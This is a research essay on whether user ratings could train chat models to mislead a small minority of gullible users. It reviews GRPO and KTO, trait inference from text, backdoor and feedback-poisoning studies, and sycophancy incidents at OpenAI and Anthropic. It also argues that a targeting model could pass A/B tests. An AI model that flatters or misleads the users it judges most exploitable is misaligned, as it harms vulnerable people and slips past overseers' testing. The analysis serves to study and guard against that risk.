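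The usual way of training against a reward model removes the context part of the score, which is the same for every reply to a prompt. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a widely used algorithm called group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The policy writes a group of replies to the same prompt (64 in the original experiments), a reward model scores each one, and the algorithm subtracts the group's average. As *Le Critique* (2026) explains, training then makes the replies that scored above the average more likely and the rest less likely. Suppose three honest replies score 55 and a misleading one scores 65. The average is 57.5, so the misleading reply gets +7.5 and each honest one gets −2.5. If people in this context rated every reply 20 points higher, these results would be the same.

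The original version of GRPO also divides by the group's standard deviation, which measures how widely the scores spread. If the misleading reply scored 56 instead of 65, its lead would be a tenth as large, but all four numbers would be the same as before after the division. A cue barely reliable enough to give the misleading reply a lead could then change the policy about as much as a perfect one. In practice, replies also differ in length, tone and accuracy, which keeps the spread from shrinking so much.

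Paired comparisons also remove the context part, but training directly on single ratings, as in the therapy-talk experiment, may not remove it. KTO measures each reply against a reference point, which Ethayarajh and colleagues estimate once per small batch of examples rather than once per context. They also prove that, with the reference point fixed, adding an amount to the reward that depends only on the context changes the values KTO works with but not the ideal policy.

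If users in some context give a thumbs-up to everything, KTO makes whatever the model wrote there more likely. Over many new replies these increases should mostly cancel, because the probabilities must add up to one and can't all rise. Until then they are noise, with no particular tendency to favor misleading replies over honest ones. A reward model that learns from single ratings can also credit a reply for a rating that came from the situation, as probably happened when Meta's users sent hearts as they left a chat and the chat model learned to say goodbye. This kind of error would give the model a habit it shows to everyone, but wouldn't by itself teach it to single anyone out.

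### What if nothing in the text gives the user away?

Siththaranjan and colleagues use *hidden context* to mean information that affects people's judgments but isn't part of the reward model's input, such as who the person is, how much they know, or what instructions they had. In one of their examples, a company trains a college-admissions chatbot on its customers' feedback. Most customers are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students. The reward model can't tell who is poor, so the chatbot learns to mention the grant less, even to students who need it.

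The same averaging protects gameable users. When nothing distinguishes them from other users, they make up 2% of the users in every context, and feedback from the other 98% outweighs theirs.

How the averaging works depends on the kind of rating. Thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings of single replies give average approval, so the sizes of the gain and the loss both matter. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that paired comparisons instead rank replies by *Borda count*, the average probability that people prefer a reply to the alternatives. If there are only two replies and people always choose the one they like better, the winner is the reply that more than half of them prefer.

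That makes pairs somewhat safer in the worked example. Training on thumbs rewards misleading when a third of the people in a context are gameable, while training on pairs does so only when half are. If the cue appeared with 1.5% of other users, about 40% of the people showing it would be gameable, so training on thumbs would reward misleading them and training on pairs wouldn't. The advantage disappears if other users barely mind a misleading reply and gameable users barely like it, because pairs don't record how strongly anyone feels. The advantage would reverse if $l$ were larger than $g$. Siththaranjan and colleagues see the same trade-off. Giving weight to strong preferences would help the low-income students, but they warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences "could be quite dangerous".

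With more than two replies, the result also depends on which other replies are in the data. Shirali and colleagues give an example with three possible replies and two equally common types of user, one preferring the first reply and the other the second. The second reply wins when the third makes up 2% of the alternatives, but the first wins when the third makes up 4%. Users' preferences are the same in both cases, and more data wouldn't remove the effect. In another example, a third of users love long summaries, a third love short ones, and a third slightly prefer medium. Paired training favors the medium summary, even though its average reward is lower. A policy that can't tell users apart might similarly learn to give a vague reply that few people mind.

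These theorems assume unlimited comparisons and a reward model that can represent any pattern. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) points out that real training has neither. The comparisons are sparse, and the reward model has to generalize from some prompts to others, so the actual ranking may differ from the Borda count.

It can also be hard to tell from the data whether there are different types of user at all. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) examines when researchers can trace disagreement in paired data to lasting differences between people, and when it may come from people who had no real preference but had to choose. The reward model learns the average in each context either way, so the distinction doesn't affect training, but an auditor looking for gameable users in a company's data would need to know which explanation is right.

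Siththaranjan and colleagues propose detecting hidden context by having the reward model predict a range of scores for each reply instead of a single one. They tested this on Anthropic's HH-RLHF data, where some raters judged which reply was more helpful and others judged which was less harmful. In one version of the method, the visible text accounted for 89% of the variation in scores on the helpfulness data and 77% on the harmlessness data, but only 53% when the team mixed the two without saying which was which. In another version, the reward model preferred a reply that evaded safety rules in 32% of cases when the team scored replies by the average of the predicted range, and in 13% when they used the bottom of the range.

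The same approach could discourage some targeting. If half of the users who show a cue love a misleading reply and half dislike it, the scores range widely and the lowest are low, so the reply is penalized. But when a cue reliably predicts who will like the reply, nearly everyone who shows it gives a similar score, and the penalty disappears. The method would therefore have done little to protect the gameable users in therapy-talk.

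### How much does text reveal about the person who wrote it?

For *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (2026), Zaman and Garimella collected the complete ChatGPT histories of 1,057 volunteers in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. They removed messages in which users stated things like their age, gender or religion, then asked Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, to guess each person's country, gender and age bracket from the remaining messages. On a scale where 1 is perfect, it scored 0.86 for country, 0.76 for gender and 0.51 for age. Always guessing the most common answer would have scored 0.26, 0.52 and 0.23. The first 5% of a history was typically enough to guess country and gender.

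These results translate roughly into the ratios above. The model recognized three quarters of the Nigerians and placed almost nobody else in Nigeria, which gives a ratio in the hundreds. It labeled half of the women and about 8% of the men as women, a ratio of about 6. The ratio was under 3 for ages 35–44, and the model didn't correctly identify anyone aged 45 or over. So how well text reveals a trait can vary greatly from trait to trait. Only the guesses about country would clear the bar of 24.5 in the worked example.

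The errors followed stereotypes, as the model tended to classify people who asked technical questions as male and people who wrote fluent English as American. A reward model wouldn't necessarily make the same mistakes, because it learns from people's ratings rather than from guesses about who they are. It also generally has less text to work with. For someone with a thousand messages, 5% of the history is fifty messages, whereas Meta's training examples contain at most ten earlier turns. But users often volunteer information that the researchers removed. Before the filtering, 34.5% of messages contained something personal, and about one in nine of those concerned the user's mood, personality or state of mind.

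Gullibility and dependence are presumably closer to personality than to nationality, and models are worse at judging personality. In *Can LLMs Assess Personality?* (2026), a chatbot interviewed people and estimated five standard traits. Its estimates had correlations of 0.38 to 0.58 with questionnaire scores, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Earlier studies that had models read existing text, such as Facebook posts, found correlations of roughly 0.25 to 0.40.

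Suppose gameability is a trait of this kind and follows a bell curve, with the top 2% of users counting as gameable. If a model's estimates correlate with the truth at 0.5, about 17% of the people it ranks in the top 2% will be gameable. That is half the share required for misleading them to bring a net gain in the worked example. Misleading would bring a net gain only for users with much higher estimates, about four in ten thousand. At a correlation of 0.3, it would do so for almost nobody.

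That may be too reassuring, because being gameable probably depends on more than personality. A man who takes hard advice well on most subjects may want to hear tonight that one drink won't hurt, and he may phrase his question in a way that shows it. That phrasing is much better evidence of how he'll rate the next reply than of his character. The reward model can learn this link directly from ratings, without estimating a trait. None of these studies measured how well text predicts whether someone will approve of a misleading reply, which is the figure needed to apply the threshold.

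Text can also identify individuals. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) gave an AI agent internet access and pseudonymous material from users of the Hacker News forum and from people whom Anthropic had interviewed. The agent identified many of them with high precision. Targeting a user doesn't require identifying them so exactly, but the result shows how much a conversation can reveal about someone even after their name is removed.

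### Do models already use these cues?

Training would need to change less if the model already kept track of the user and adjusted its replies to match. There is good evidence that chat models do this. Chen, Wu and colleagues, in *What Kind of User Are You?*, found patterns inside several open models that correspond to guesses about the user's gender, age, education and social status. Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández, in *Reading Between the Prompts*, found that models infer such things from stereotypical hints in a conversation. According to *Linear socio-demographic representations emerge in Large Language Models from indirect cues* (2025), these guesses also change which careers and activities a model recommends. Commercial models that decline requests for career suggestions "as a woman" still act on an inferred gender.

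*User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* (Holmov, Huang and colleagues, 2026) examined thirteen user attributes, including how much the user trusts AI. The researchers used three open models of 7 to 8 billion weights, about 27,000 real conversations and 31,000 prompts written to get around safety rules. They asked the model multiple-choice questions about the user in each conversation, then trained a small add-on to find the answers in the network's internal activity. The add-on could also change those answers. In Llama-3.1-8B, it switched the model's answer to a chosen alternative 78% of the time, compared with 13% for a random change of the same size, but it also switched answers about other attributes 37% of the time.

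In one experiment, changing what the model took the user's intent to be also changed its willingness to refuse the same harmful request. In a model like this, ratings could strengthen an existing link between its beliefs about the user and how carefully it behaves. However, the experiment measured only what the models believed about users, and those beliefs may often be wrong.

Holmov and colleagues also compared traits stated outright with traits that users hint at naturally. Simple detectors trained on prompts that began with an explicit statement about the user scored 0.98 or 0.99 out of 1 on similar prompts, but only about 0.4 on natural conversations. Detectors trained on natural conversations scored about 0.7 on that same kind of conversation. Models apparently represent a stated trait somewhat differently from one they have inferred. The notes in therapy-talk stated the gullible traits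 almost outright, so a model's success with them is weak evidence that it would recognize the same people in ordinary chat. A tester who adds "this user is gullible" to a prompt could also miss targeting that a model had learned from natural conversation.

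## How many ratings from gameable users would it take?

A reliable cue can make misleading replies the better-rated ones, but training can teach a model to give them only if the data contain enough examples. Williams and colleagues argue that the number of examples from gameable users matters, not their share of the data. They point out that a language model can talk about Paris without 5% of its training text being about Paris. Their 2% result fits this claim, but they didn't test number and share separately. Their published settings suggest that every round had the same number of conversations, in which case both fell together as gameable users became rarer.

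### Evidence from planted triggers

Most of the evidence on how many bad examples are needed, and what share of the training data they must make up, comes from security research in which someone deliberately plants a backdoor through that data. The largest study is *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* by Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), a collaboration that included the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion weights, and planted a trigger that made the models write gibberish. At every size, 250 planted documents were enough and 100 were not, although the largest models were trained on more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest models' training text.

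The same pattern appeared when the team further trained finished chat models so that a trigger switched off their refusals. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 made little difference. In its summary of the study, Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or for more complex and harmful behavior.

Evidence on complex behavior is starting to appear. Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) report 161 training runs in *SilentCall*. The number of planted examples mattered but their share didn't, and nothing took hold below 750 examples. The behavior mostly stayed tied to its trigger only if there were at least as many ordinary examples as planted ones. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026), a planted behavior appeared on at most 1.4% of prompts when the planted share was 0.01% or less. So 250 examples shouldn't be treated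 as a general constant, because more complex behaviors seem to need more.

*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) tested a case closer to user feedback. The attacker was a single user who could only write prompts and vote on the replies, but those votes changed the model for everyone. When the team mixed 100 of the attacker's votes with 10,000 ordinary ratings, a model with 7 billion weights chose a false financial headline in 73% of multiple-choice questions, up from 34%. The team suggests that ordinary feedback doesn't cancel the attacker's votes because it is "largely orthogonal" to them, meaning that it concerns other subjects.

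The effect was much weaker when the model answered in its own words. In most settings it reverted to its original answer, and even with 5,000 hostile votes in a set of 10,000 it gave the false answer only 16% of the time. A bad coding habit was much easier to instill, appearing in 60% of freely written answers after only 200 hostile votes in 2,000. Hillel and colleagues think that strengthening a model's existing tendency is easier than overturning what it has learned. Models already tend to flatter, so misleading a user by agreeing with him may be closer to the coding case.

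Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *PoisonBench*, altered part of the paired preference data used to train 22 models. The effect grew roughly with the logarithm of the altered share. In one type of attack, average success ranged from under 1% to over 80% across models, and larger models weren't consistently more resistant. Because the altered examples replaced part of a fixed dataset, their number and share rose together, so the result doesn't show which mattered.

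### Why the share still matters for natural cues

An attacker picks a trigger that ordinary users don't write, so almost nothing in the clean data contradicts the planted examples. Natural cues, however, also come from users who aren't gameable. In the previous section's example, these users are about half of the people who show the better cue, and they tend to give the misleading reply a thumbs-down. They are rating the same replies in the same context, so their ratings counteract those of the gameable users.

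For a cue like this, whether misleading replies earn better ratings depends partly on the share of gameable users, because of the threshold in the previous section. Collecting more ratings makes the result clearer in the training data. With the worse cue, which 5% of other users show, honest replies earn better ratings. Ten times as many ratings would include ten times as many from gameable users, but would only make the advantage of honest replies clearer.

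The claim about numbers is right for planted triggers and for therapy-talk, where only gameable users had the gullible traits, but it is too strong as a general rule about user feedback.

### How much data would the 2% example need?

Suppose again, for illustration, that 2% of users are gameable, and that half of them show a cue that 1% of other users also show. Among users who show the cue, 65.25% approve of a misleading reply and 54.95% approve of an honest one, a gap of 10.3 points. Assume also that each conversation gets one rating, that all users are equally likely to rate, and that every conversation gives the model a chance to mislead.

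A standard statistical test can then give a rough idea of the data needed. Let $p_m$ and $p_h$ be the approval rates of misleading and honest replies, $d$ the gap between them, and $k$ the number of honest replies for each misleading one. The number of rated misleading replies needed where the cue appears is about

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2}{d^2}\left(p_m(1-p_m) + \frac{p_h(1-p_h)}{k}\right)$$

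The constants are for a test that detects a real gap 80% of the time and reports a gap 5% of the time when none exists. If one reply in ten misleads, $n$ is about 188. It falls to about 168 if one in a thousand does, because there are then enough honest replies to estimate their approval rate almost exactly.

The cue appears in about 2% of conversations, so in the first case the company would need about 95,000 rated conversations, with gameable users supplying about 1,900 of the ratings. In the second case it would need about 8.5 million, with gameable users supplying about 170,000. In either case, only about 90 of the gameable users' ratings would be for misleading replies to users who showed the cue.

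The number of conversations needed depends on how often people rate replies. *BlenderBot 3* (2022) reports thumbs on about 7% of replies from a public research chatbot run by Meta. *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (2023), which covers 227,000 conversations with Meta's public chatbot, reports 4.8%, with 31% of users leaving at least one rating. Rates are much lower in a working tool. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) reports thumbs on 0.6% of turns among 372 developers using a coding assistant inside Google. Meta AI users leave hearts on about 0.1% of messages.

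| Service | Share of replies with a rating | Replies needed if one in ten misleads | Replies needed if one in a thousand misleads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's public chatbot, 2023 | 4.8% | 2 million | 180 million |
| Google's coding assistant, 2025 | 0.6% | 16 million | 1.4 billion |
| Meta AI, hearts only | 0.1% | 170 million | 16 billion |

The number in the last row is higher than we would expect from the rating rate alone, because hearts are rare for both kinds of reply and the reward model has to compare two very small numbers. The row depends on the assumption that hearts are proportional to approval.

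Some of the assumptions are generous, since most conversations don't give the model an opening to mislead anyone. If one in a hundred did, every figure in the table would be a hundred times larger. Even then, traffic would not be much of an obstacle for a service sending a billion replies a day. At the Google assistant's rating rate, it would collect enough ratings in less than two days in the easier case and about five months in the harder one.

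The size of the training set might be the limiting factor. Meta's million training examples contained 100,000 hearts. Under the assumptions above, with one reply in ten misleading, about 200 of those hearts would be for misleading replies to users who showed the cue, fewer than the 300 or so the test would need. If only one conversation in a hundred gave the model a chance to mislead, there would be about two. A company that trains on a small sample of its traffic leaves out most of the rare cases from which a model could learn targeting.

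Real ratings are also noisy. Paid workers who looked at rated replies in *BlenderBot 3* agreed with 70% of the likes and 79% of the dislikes. Some of that disagreement may reflect taste, and a gameable user's thumbs-up for bad advice is the sort of rating another person would dispute. But if one rating in five came out the opposite of what the user meant, the ten-point gap would shrink to six, and the data needed would roughly triple. A slightly worse cue would increase the data needed even more. If 1.5% of other users showed it instead of 1%, the gap would fall from ten points to about four, and the company would need about six times as many misleading replies.

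Other considerations make the estimate too high. Training doesn't require statistical significance. With only 50 ratings of misleading replies where the cue appears, misleading replies would already look better than honest ones more than nine times in ten. Some of the many cues available to a reward model will look useful by chance, but guarding against such false alarms among ten thousand cues would raise the number of ratings needed less than fourfold. The ratings also don't all have to concern the same subject. Williams and colleagues found that harmful behavior learned on one topic consistently carried over to others in the same environment, so gamblers' ratings could help teach a model to mislead smokers.

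Users also react in words far more often than they click. Nam and colleagues detected positive or negative sentiment in about 8% of turns, over thirteen times the rate of thumbs. *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful* (2024) reports that nearly half of a sample of multi-turn conversations contained feedback in the user's own words. A company that turned such remarks into training labels would need far less traffic, but it would mostly collect complaints, since about seven in eight of the reactions at Google were negative. A complaint about an honest reply discourages that reply without showing the model what the user would have preferred.

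### Can the model find the misleading reply?

The hundredfold difference between the two cases comes from how often the model misleads before training, since people can rate only the replies it writes. An attacker can write prompts that bring out the reply he wants, but a gameable user asking about his tablets can rate only whatever reply he happens to get. A starting rate of one misleading reply in ten is plausible for something mild, such as leaving out a warning, but even one in a thousand may be far too high for a safety-trained model telling someone to use heroin.

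In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) examined this obstacle directly. They trained 11 chat models, with 0.5 to 14 billion weights, on versions of therapy-talk, action-advice and political-questions in which half of the users were gameable. They used GRPO with groups of five replies, so a reply that a model gives one time in a thousand would appear in only about one group in 200. Williams and colleagues selected from much larger batches, so a rare reply that scored well was more likely to influence training.

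In therapy-talk, the larger models mostly resisted, even though misleading replies could still earn high scores. Safety training seems to be the reason. Two models of about 7 billion weights without safety training learned to exploit gameable users about as much as the smallest chat models did, while safety-trained models of the same size showed little or no exploitation. The models that resisted also found harmless ways to please users, such as asking questions, which the simulated users in therapy-talk liked.

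This protection was not dependable. A model with 4 billion weights behaved well for the first half of training, then deteriorated sharply and ended up worse than the two smaller models in its family. Sampling a hundred replies from each model before training didn't reliably predict which models would go wrong. In the other two environments, the larger models exploited gameable users more than the smaller ones did. The cues there were in the users' writing style, such as an approval-seeking tone, and Eshuijs and colleagues think larger models are better at noticing them. Each run used only 600 messages, or 3,000 replies, but every reply got a score and half of the users were gameable.

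A model can also reach an extreme reply through a series of mild ones. Williams and colleagues suspect that their model got past its safety training so quickly because each round rewarded subtle changes to replies that started out unproblematic. However, small steps produce small differences in ratings. If half of the replies where the cue appears were slightly softer than the rest, and users approved of the softer ones two percentage points more often, detecting that gap would take about a million rated conversations. This requires fewer ratings than waiting for a reply that appears once in a thousand times, and for a reply that appears once in a million, it may be the only practical way. But the company would need to collect ratings again after each step.

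A reward model also lets the policy explore without new human ratings. If each of the 10,000 updates in Meta's training covered 128 prompts with four replies each, the chat model wrote about five million replies. If one in a thousand were misleading, about a hundred of those would go to users who showed the cue. The reward model could score them highly without having seen a rated reply quite like them, if it had learned from milder examples that people who write this way like to be encouraged, though it could be wrong about that.

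### Does the behavior stay with the users who reward it?

So far, the estimate treats conversations with the cue and conversations without it as separate. But a model uses the same weights for both, and OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes what can happen as a result. ChatGPT let users choose a personality, and the reward used to train the "Nerdy" one happened to favor metaphors about goblins and similar creatures. Nerdy produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, a rate nearly 80 times that of all other responses combined.

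OpenAI applied the reward only under the Nerdy instructions, but the habit still spread. During training, mentions of goblins rose by nearly the same proportion without those instructions as with them. Northeastern Global News (2026) reports increases of 3,881% for Nerdy, 737% for Quirky and 453% for Cynical, while Professional and Efficient barely changed or fell slightly. The habit seems to have spread most to personalities that resembled Nerdy. Reuse of the model's own output probably helped, because OpenAI found many goblins in the example replies it used to train GPT-5.5, a later model that never had the Nerdy personality but mentioned goblins even more.

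The goblin case shows that a large commercial model can learn a behavior from a reward confined to a small share of its conversations, and that the behavior may spread to the rest. The behavior was harmless, though, and the reward came from OpenAI's own scoring rather than users' ratings. Misleading replies that earned good ratings from gameable users would probably spread first to people who write like those users.

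Unlike goblins, misleading replies would get much lower ratings from the other users. In the 2% example, approval falls by about 19 points when the model misleads users who don't show the cue. A gap that large takes only about 50 rated misleading replies to detect, and there are about 50 times as many conversations without the cue as with it. The company could therefore detect this drop in approval more than a hundred times sooner than it could detect the gain from misleading users who show the cue.

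This could make targeting more precise by teaching the model to mislead only where the cue appears. It could also prevent targeting, because the effects of disapproval can carry over between contexts, just as those of approval can. If a model learns early that misleading replies get bad ratings, it may stop writing them to everyone, including the gameable users who would have rewarded them. The outcome depends on how sharply the model already distinguishes the two groups when training begins.

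## What do real users' ratings reward, and what happened when companies trained on them?

The worked examples so far use made-up approval rates. Companies rarely publish how users rate replies that mislead them, but a study of Claude, Anthropic's assistant, comes close. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for conversations with what they call *disempowerment potential*. It comes in three forms:

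- *Reality distortion potential*: the conversation could leave the user with false beliefs. In a moderate case, Claude goes along with a questionable belief. In a severe one, it confirms a delusion, such as a government plot against the user.
- *Value judgment distortion potential*: the user hands moral judgments over to Claude, for example by regularly asking it whether he is a good person.
- *Action distortion potential*: the user hands over personal decisions, for example by having Claude write every message to a girlfriend and sending them unchanged.

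The researchers measured the potential for harm because a transcript rarely shows what a user really values or what they did afterwards. They looked separately for signs that harm had occurred, such as expressions of regret, and called those cases *actualized*. Of the three forms, only reality distortion is close to what "misleading" has meant so far, while the other two are more about dependence.

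One version of Claude screened out irrelevant conversations, such as coding help, and a stronger version graded the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. More than 95% of its grades were within one level of a human's, which is a loose standard on a four-level scale. Anthropic estimates that in 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025, severe cases occurred in about one in 1,300 conversations for reality distortion, one in 2,100 for value judgments and one in 6,000 for actions. Moderate cases were at least five times as common as severe ones.

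To study ratings, the team used a different sample of more than 500,000 conversations, from late 2024 to late 2025, in which users had clicked thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential were rated thumbs-up more often than the average rated conversation. This was true of all three forms and consistent across topics, so it doesn't arise merely because users rate conversations about some topics, such as relationships, more generously than others, such as coding.

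Ratings were more mixed in the actualized cases. They fell well below average when users showed signs of having acted against their values or adopted someone else's moral judgment, presumably because many of those users had come back to complain. Some of them had sent messages that Claude wrote for them and immediately regretted it. But ratings can't reflect harm that users haven't noticed, and users who had adopted false beliefs and appeared to act on them still rated their conversations above average.

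### Do the Claude ratings show that users differ?

Real users' ratings don't directly show what users reward. Each rating covers a whole conversation, and there is no record of how the same user would have rated a more careful one.

The grades also depend on what the user does. A conversation counts as severe for value judgments when the user systematically hands moral questions to Claude, with remarks like "I only trust your ethical guidance". Someone who writes that probably approves of most of what Claude tells him. Suppose that trusting users approve of 80% of their conversations and other users approve of 60%, whatever Claude writes. If trusting users have three quarters of the flagged conversations and a tenth of the rest, approval will be 75% for flagged conversations and 62% for unflagged ones. This 13-point gap appears even though nobody in the example prefers a disempowering reply.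 It comes entirely from the context part of the reward, which can't teach targeting.

This objection is weaker for reality distortion, where the grade depends mainly on what Claude wrote. The users who adopted false beliefs and kept giving good ratings are probably the closest match in published data to real gameable users. Signs of adopted false beliefs appeared in 0.048% of the December conversations (about one in 2,100). At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day, the example Sharma and colleagues use, would have about 48,000 such conversations daily. If users rated one in a hundred of them, the company would collect about 480 ratings a day. The 2% example needed only about 90 ratings from gameable users who had shown the cue and received a misleading reply, so a very large service may well have enough of these users. However, their beliefs ranged from surveillance by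 intelligence agencies to the hidden love of an acquaintance, and no single cue would cover them all.

It is less clear that these ratings would teach targeting. Suppose a man is convinced that his colleagues are following him, and asks whether he is crazy. A uniformly sycophantic model tells him he isn't and gets a thumbs-up. The ratings would teach targeting only if other people described the same suspicion but preferred to hear that it is probably a coincidence, and the model could tell them apart from him. The study doesn't compare these two groups.

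The researchers also graded the rated conversations for four *amplifying factors*: whether the user was in a vulnerable state, was emotionally attached to Claude, depended on it to get through the day, or treated it as an authority. Some users told Claude that it was the only one who understood them, or that it knew better than they did, which closely resembles the invented cues in the earlier examples. In the December sample, about one conversation in 300 showed severe vulnerability and one in 1,200 showed severe attachment. Disempowerment potential mostly rose with the severity of each factor.

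Real users therefore do write this kind of cue, and conversations that contain it already differ from others. But Sharma and colleagues give thumbs-up rates only for all users together, so their figures don't show how the cue changes which replies users rate higher. If attached users gave more thumbs-up to distorting conversations than to careful ones, and other users did the reverse, the ratings would reward different replies for different users.

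Their data also suggest that the mix of people who rate can change. Moderate or severe potential became more common in rated conversations during 2025, rising sharply around June, although it stayed below 10%. The researchers can't say why. They suggest, as one possible explanation, that fewer people had basic failures to complain about as models improved, so vulnerable users gave a larger share of the ratings. If so, gameable users could make up more of the raters without growing in number, and training could then reward misleading them even if the cue that identifies them were less reliable.

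### A reward model that was roughly neutral

Anthropic doesn't have to use raw thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward, and Sharma and colleagues write only that ratings like these could create bad incentives if a company trained on them. They also tested a preference model, a reward model that learns to imitate human preferences. It was about the size of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and was trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless replies.

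The team prepared 360 prompts in which a user invites Claude to take over, and had Sonnet 4.5 write 32 replies to each. They then selected the reply that the preference model scored highest from increasingly large groups, which imitates increasingly strong training. The share of disempowering replies among those selected barely changed. The preference model didn't favor such replies as strongly as the thumbs data suggest, but training on its scores wouldn't have removed them either.

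"Disempowering" covers some very mild behavior. In one example, a tired user who has a deadline and hasn't eaten asks the assistant to decide for him. The higher-scoring reply tells him to eat at once, then work for 45 minutes. The other gives almost the same advice, then asks what sounds doable. Few people would say the first reply misleads him.

The average could also be neutral because the preference model favors directive replies for some kinds of user and disfavors them for others. A developer could check this without users or further training by taking one question and two fixed replies, adding or removing a remark such as "you're the only one who understands me", and seeing whether the model changes its ranking. This would directly test whether the model's preference between replies depends on context, as targeting requires, but Sharma and colleagues don't report such a test.

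### Do people prefer flattery when chance decides who gets it?

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026, *Science*) reports three experiments with 2,405 participants in the United States. The experiments assigned replies at random, which avoids the main weakness of the Claude data.

In the most realistic of the three experiments, 800 people recalled a real conflict and discussed it with an AI model for eight rounds. Half got a sycophantic model, which endorsed what they had done, and half got one that didn't. People who talked to the sycophantic model rated its replies about 0.46 points higher on a seven-point scale and were 13% more inclined to use it again. They were also 25% more convinced that they had been in the right and 10% less willing to repair the relationship. In the other two experiments, participants imagined themselves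 in a dilemma and read a single reply. Sycophantic replies scored 0.64 points higher in one experiment and 0.90 points higher in the other.

The researchers assigned replies at random, so the replies must have caused these differences. But the comparison was with a disapproving reply, not a neutral one, because participants tended to read neutral replies as approval. Some of the preference may therefore be a dislike of criticism, and an honest reply that was also kind might have done better.

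In the experiments, some of the participants' traits, including gender, agreeableness and how much they used AI, were related to their ratings. But no measured trait significantly changed how much they preferred the sycophantic replies. In the terms used earlier, the ratings had a context part and a reply part, but no clear interaction between the two.

That is weak evidence against an interaction, because the experiments were too small to detect most kinds. The average preference in the live experiment has a margin of error of about 0.2 points either way. If a trait divided the participants into equal halves, the margin for the difference between the halves would be about twice as large. The difference would have to be about 0.56 points, more than the average preference, for the experiment to have an 80% chance of detecting it. One half could like flattery four times as much as the other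 and the experiment might still miss it. If 2% of people were gameable, only about 16 of the 800 participants would have been, or eight with each model.

Each person saw only one kind of reply, so the design can't show how many people would have preferred the other kind. The margin of error implies that individual ratings had a standard deviation of roughly 1.4 points. If we picked one person from each group at random, the one with the sycophantic model would therefore have given the higher rating only about 59% of the time. This is consistent with nearly everyone slightly preferring flattery, but also with many people strongly preferring it and a large minority disliking it, and only in the second case could a model get better ratings by treating people differently.

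Another obstacle is that a model may not produce the bad reply often enough for users to reward it. Cheng and colleagues gave 11 widely used models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had judged all of these posters to be at fault, but the models sided with them 51% of the time on average. Newer models seem to do better. Anthropic found sycophancy in 9% of the conversations in which people asked Claude for guidance, but in 25% of those about relationships. It trained Claude Opus 4.7 on synthetic examples based on the situations where Claude had flattered people, and the new model's rate for relationships was half that of Opus 4.6.

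Even after that improvement, roughly one relationship conversation in eight would contain some sycophancy, close to the one misleading reply in ten in the easier case of the data estimate. Users' ratings would therefore still cover plenty of mild flattery. This is only weak evidence about seriously harmful advice, which is presumably much rarer.

### OpenAI adds thumbs to the reward

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, the model that then ran ChatGPT. The update added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra reward signal. OpenAI says this signal is often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. The update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data, among other things. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone.

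OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". Besides complimenting users, the new model validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

Before the launch, the model did well on the standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it in an A/B test, which compares users of the new version with users of the old one, seemed to like it. A few expert testers thought the model felt slightly off. OpenAI had no pre-launch test for sycophancy, and it decided to trust the users. It finished releasing the update on Friday, April 25. By Sunday the problem was clear, and OpenAI changed the system prompt that night to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the old version, which took about a day.

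This is the best public evidence that real users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings can make a major commercial model behave worse. It doesn't isolate the ratings' effect, because OpenAI made several changes at once, and the company calls its explanation an early assessment. The failure OpenAI describes is also a general one, and the company doesn't report testing whether the model flattered some kinds of user more than others. Neither Anthropic nor Meta reports a test for targeting in the work described here.

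Weakening the primary reward could also lead to targeting, making the model worse for a few users even when the change is too small to make it worse for most. In the 2% example, a penalty of more than about 10 points on misleading replies removes the incentive to target. If the primary reward supplies a 15-point penalty and a company halves that reward's weight, the penalty drops to 7.5 points. Misleading replies then have a 2.5-point advantage where the better cue appears, and a disadvantage of more than 26 points elsewhere.

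An A/B test would be unlikely to reveal a model that misleads only certain users. It would have missed GPT-4o's sycophancy, which affected users in general, because they liked the result. If a model targeted only the users whose approval it could win by misleading them, those users would be pleased and most others in the test would see no change. People caught the problem with the April update because anyone could see it after a few minutes of chatting. OpenAI has since promised to test for sycophancy before each launch, to let behavioral problems block a release even when A/B tests look good, and to give more weight to hands-on testing. These measures are sensible for a model that flatters its testers, but they would be less effective against one that flatters only certain users.

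### What did Meta's predictors learn from users?

Meta has published much more about how it uses ratings. Its character chatbots are AI personas that people create and talk to on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, and the stated goal of training them is to increase engagement. According to Nie and colleagues, the reward models receive the system prompt, the character's instructions and the conversation so far, but not a user ID or profile. The choice of character may still reveal something about the user, since a person who spends every evening with a character written as a devoted boyfriend probably differs from one who talks to a pirate.

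The team trained the main reward model on annotators' comparisons and trained smaller models to predict what a user would do after a reply. They tried five signals: continuing the chat within ten minutes, a "love" reaction, a thumbs-up, a thumbs-down, and written feedback. Only the predictors of continued chat and thumbs-up worked consistently enough to keep.

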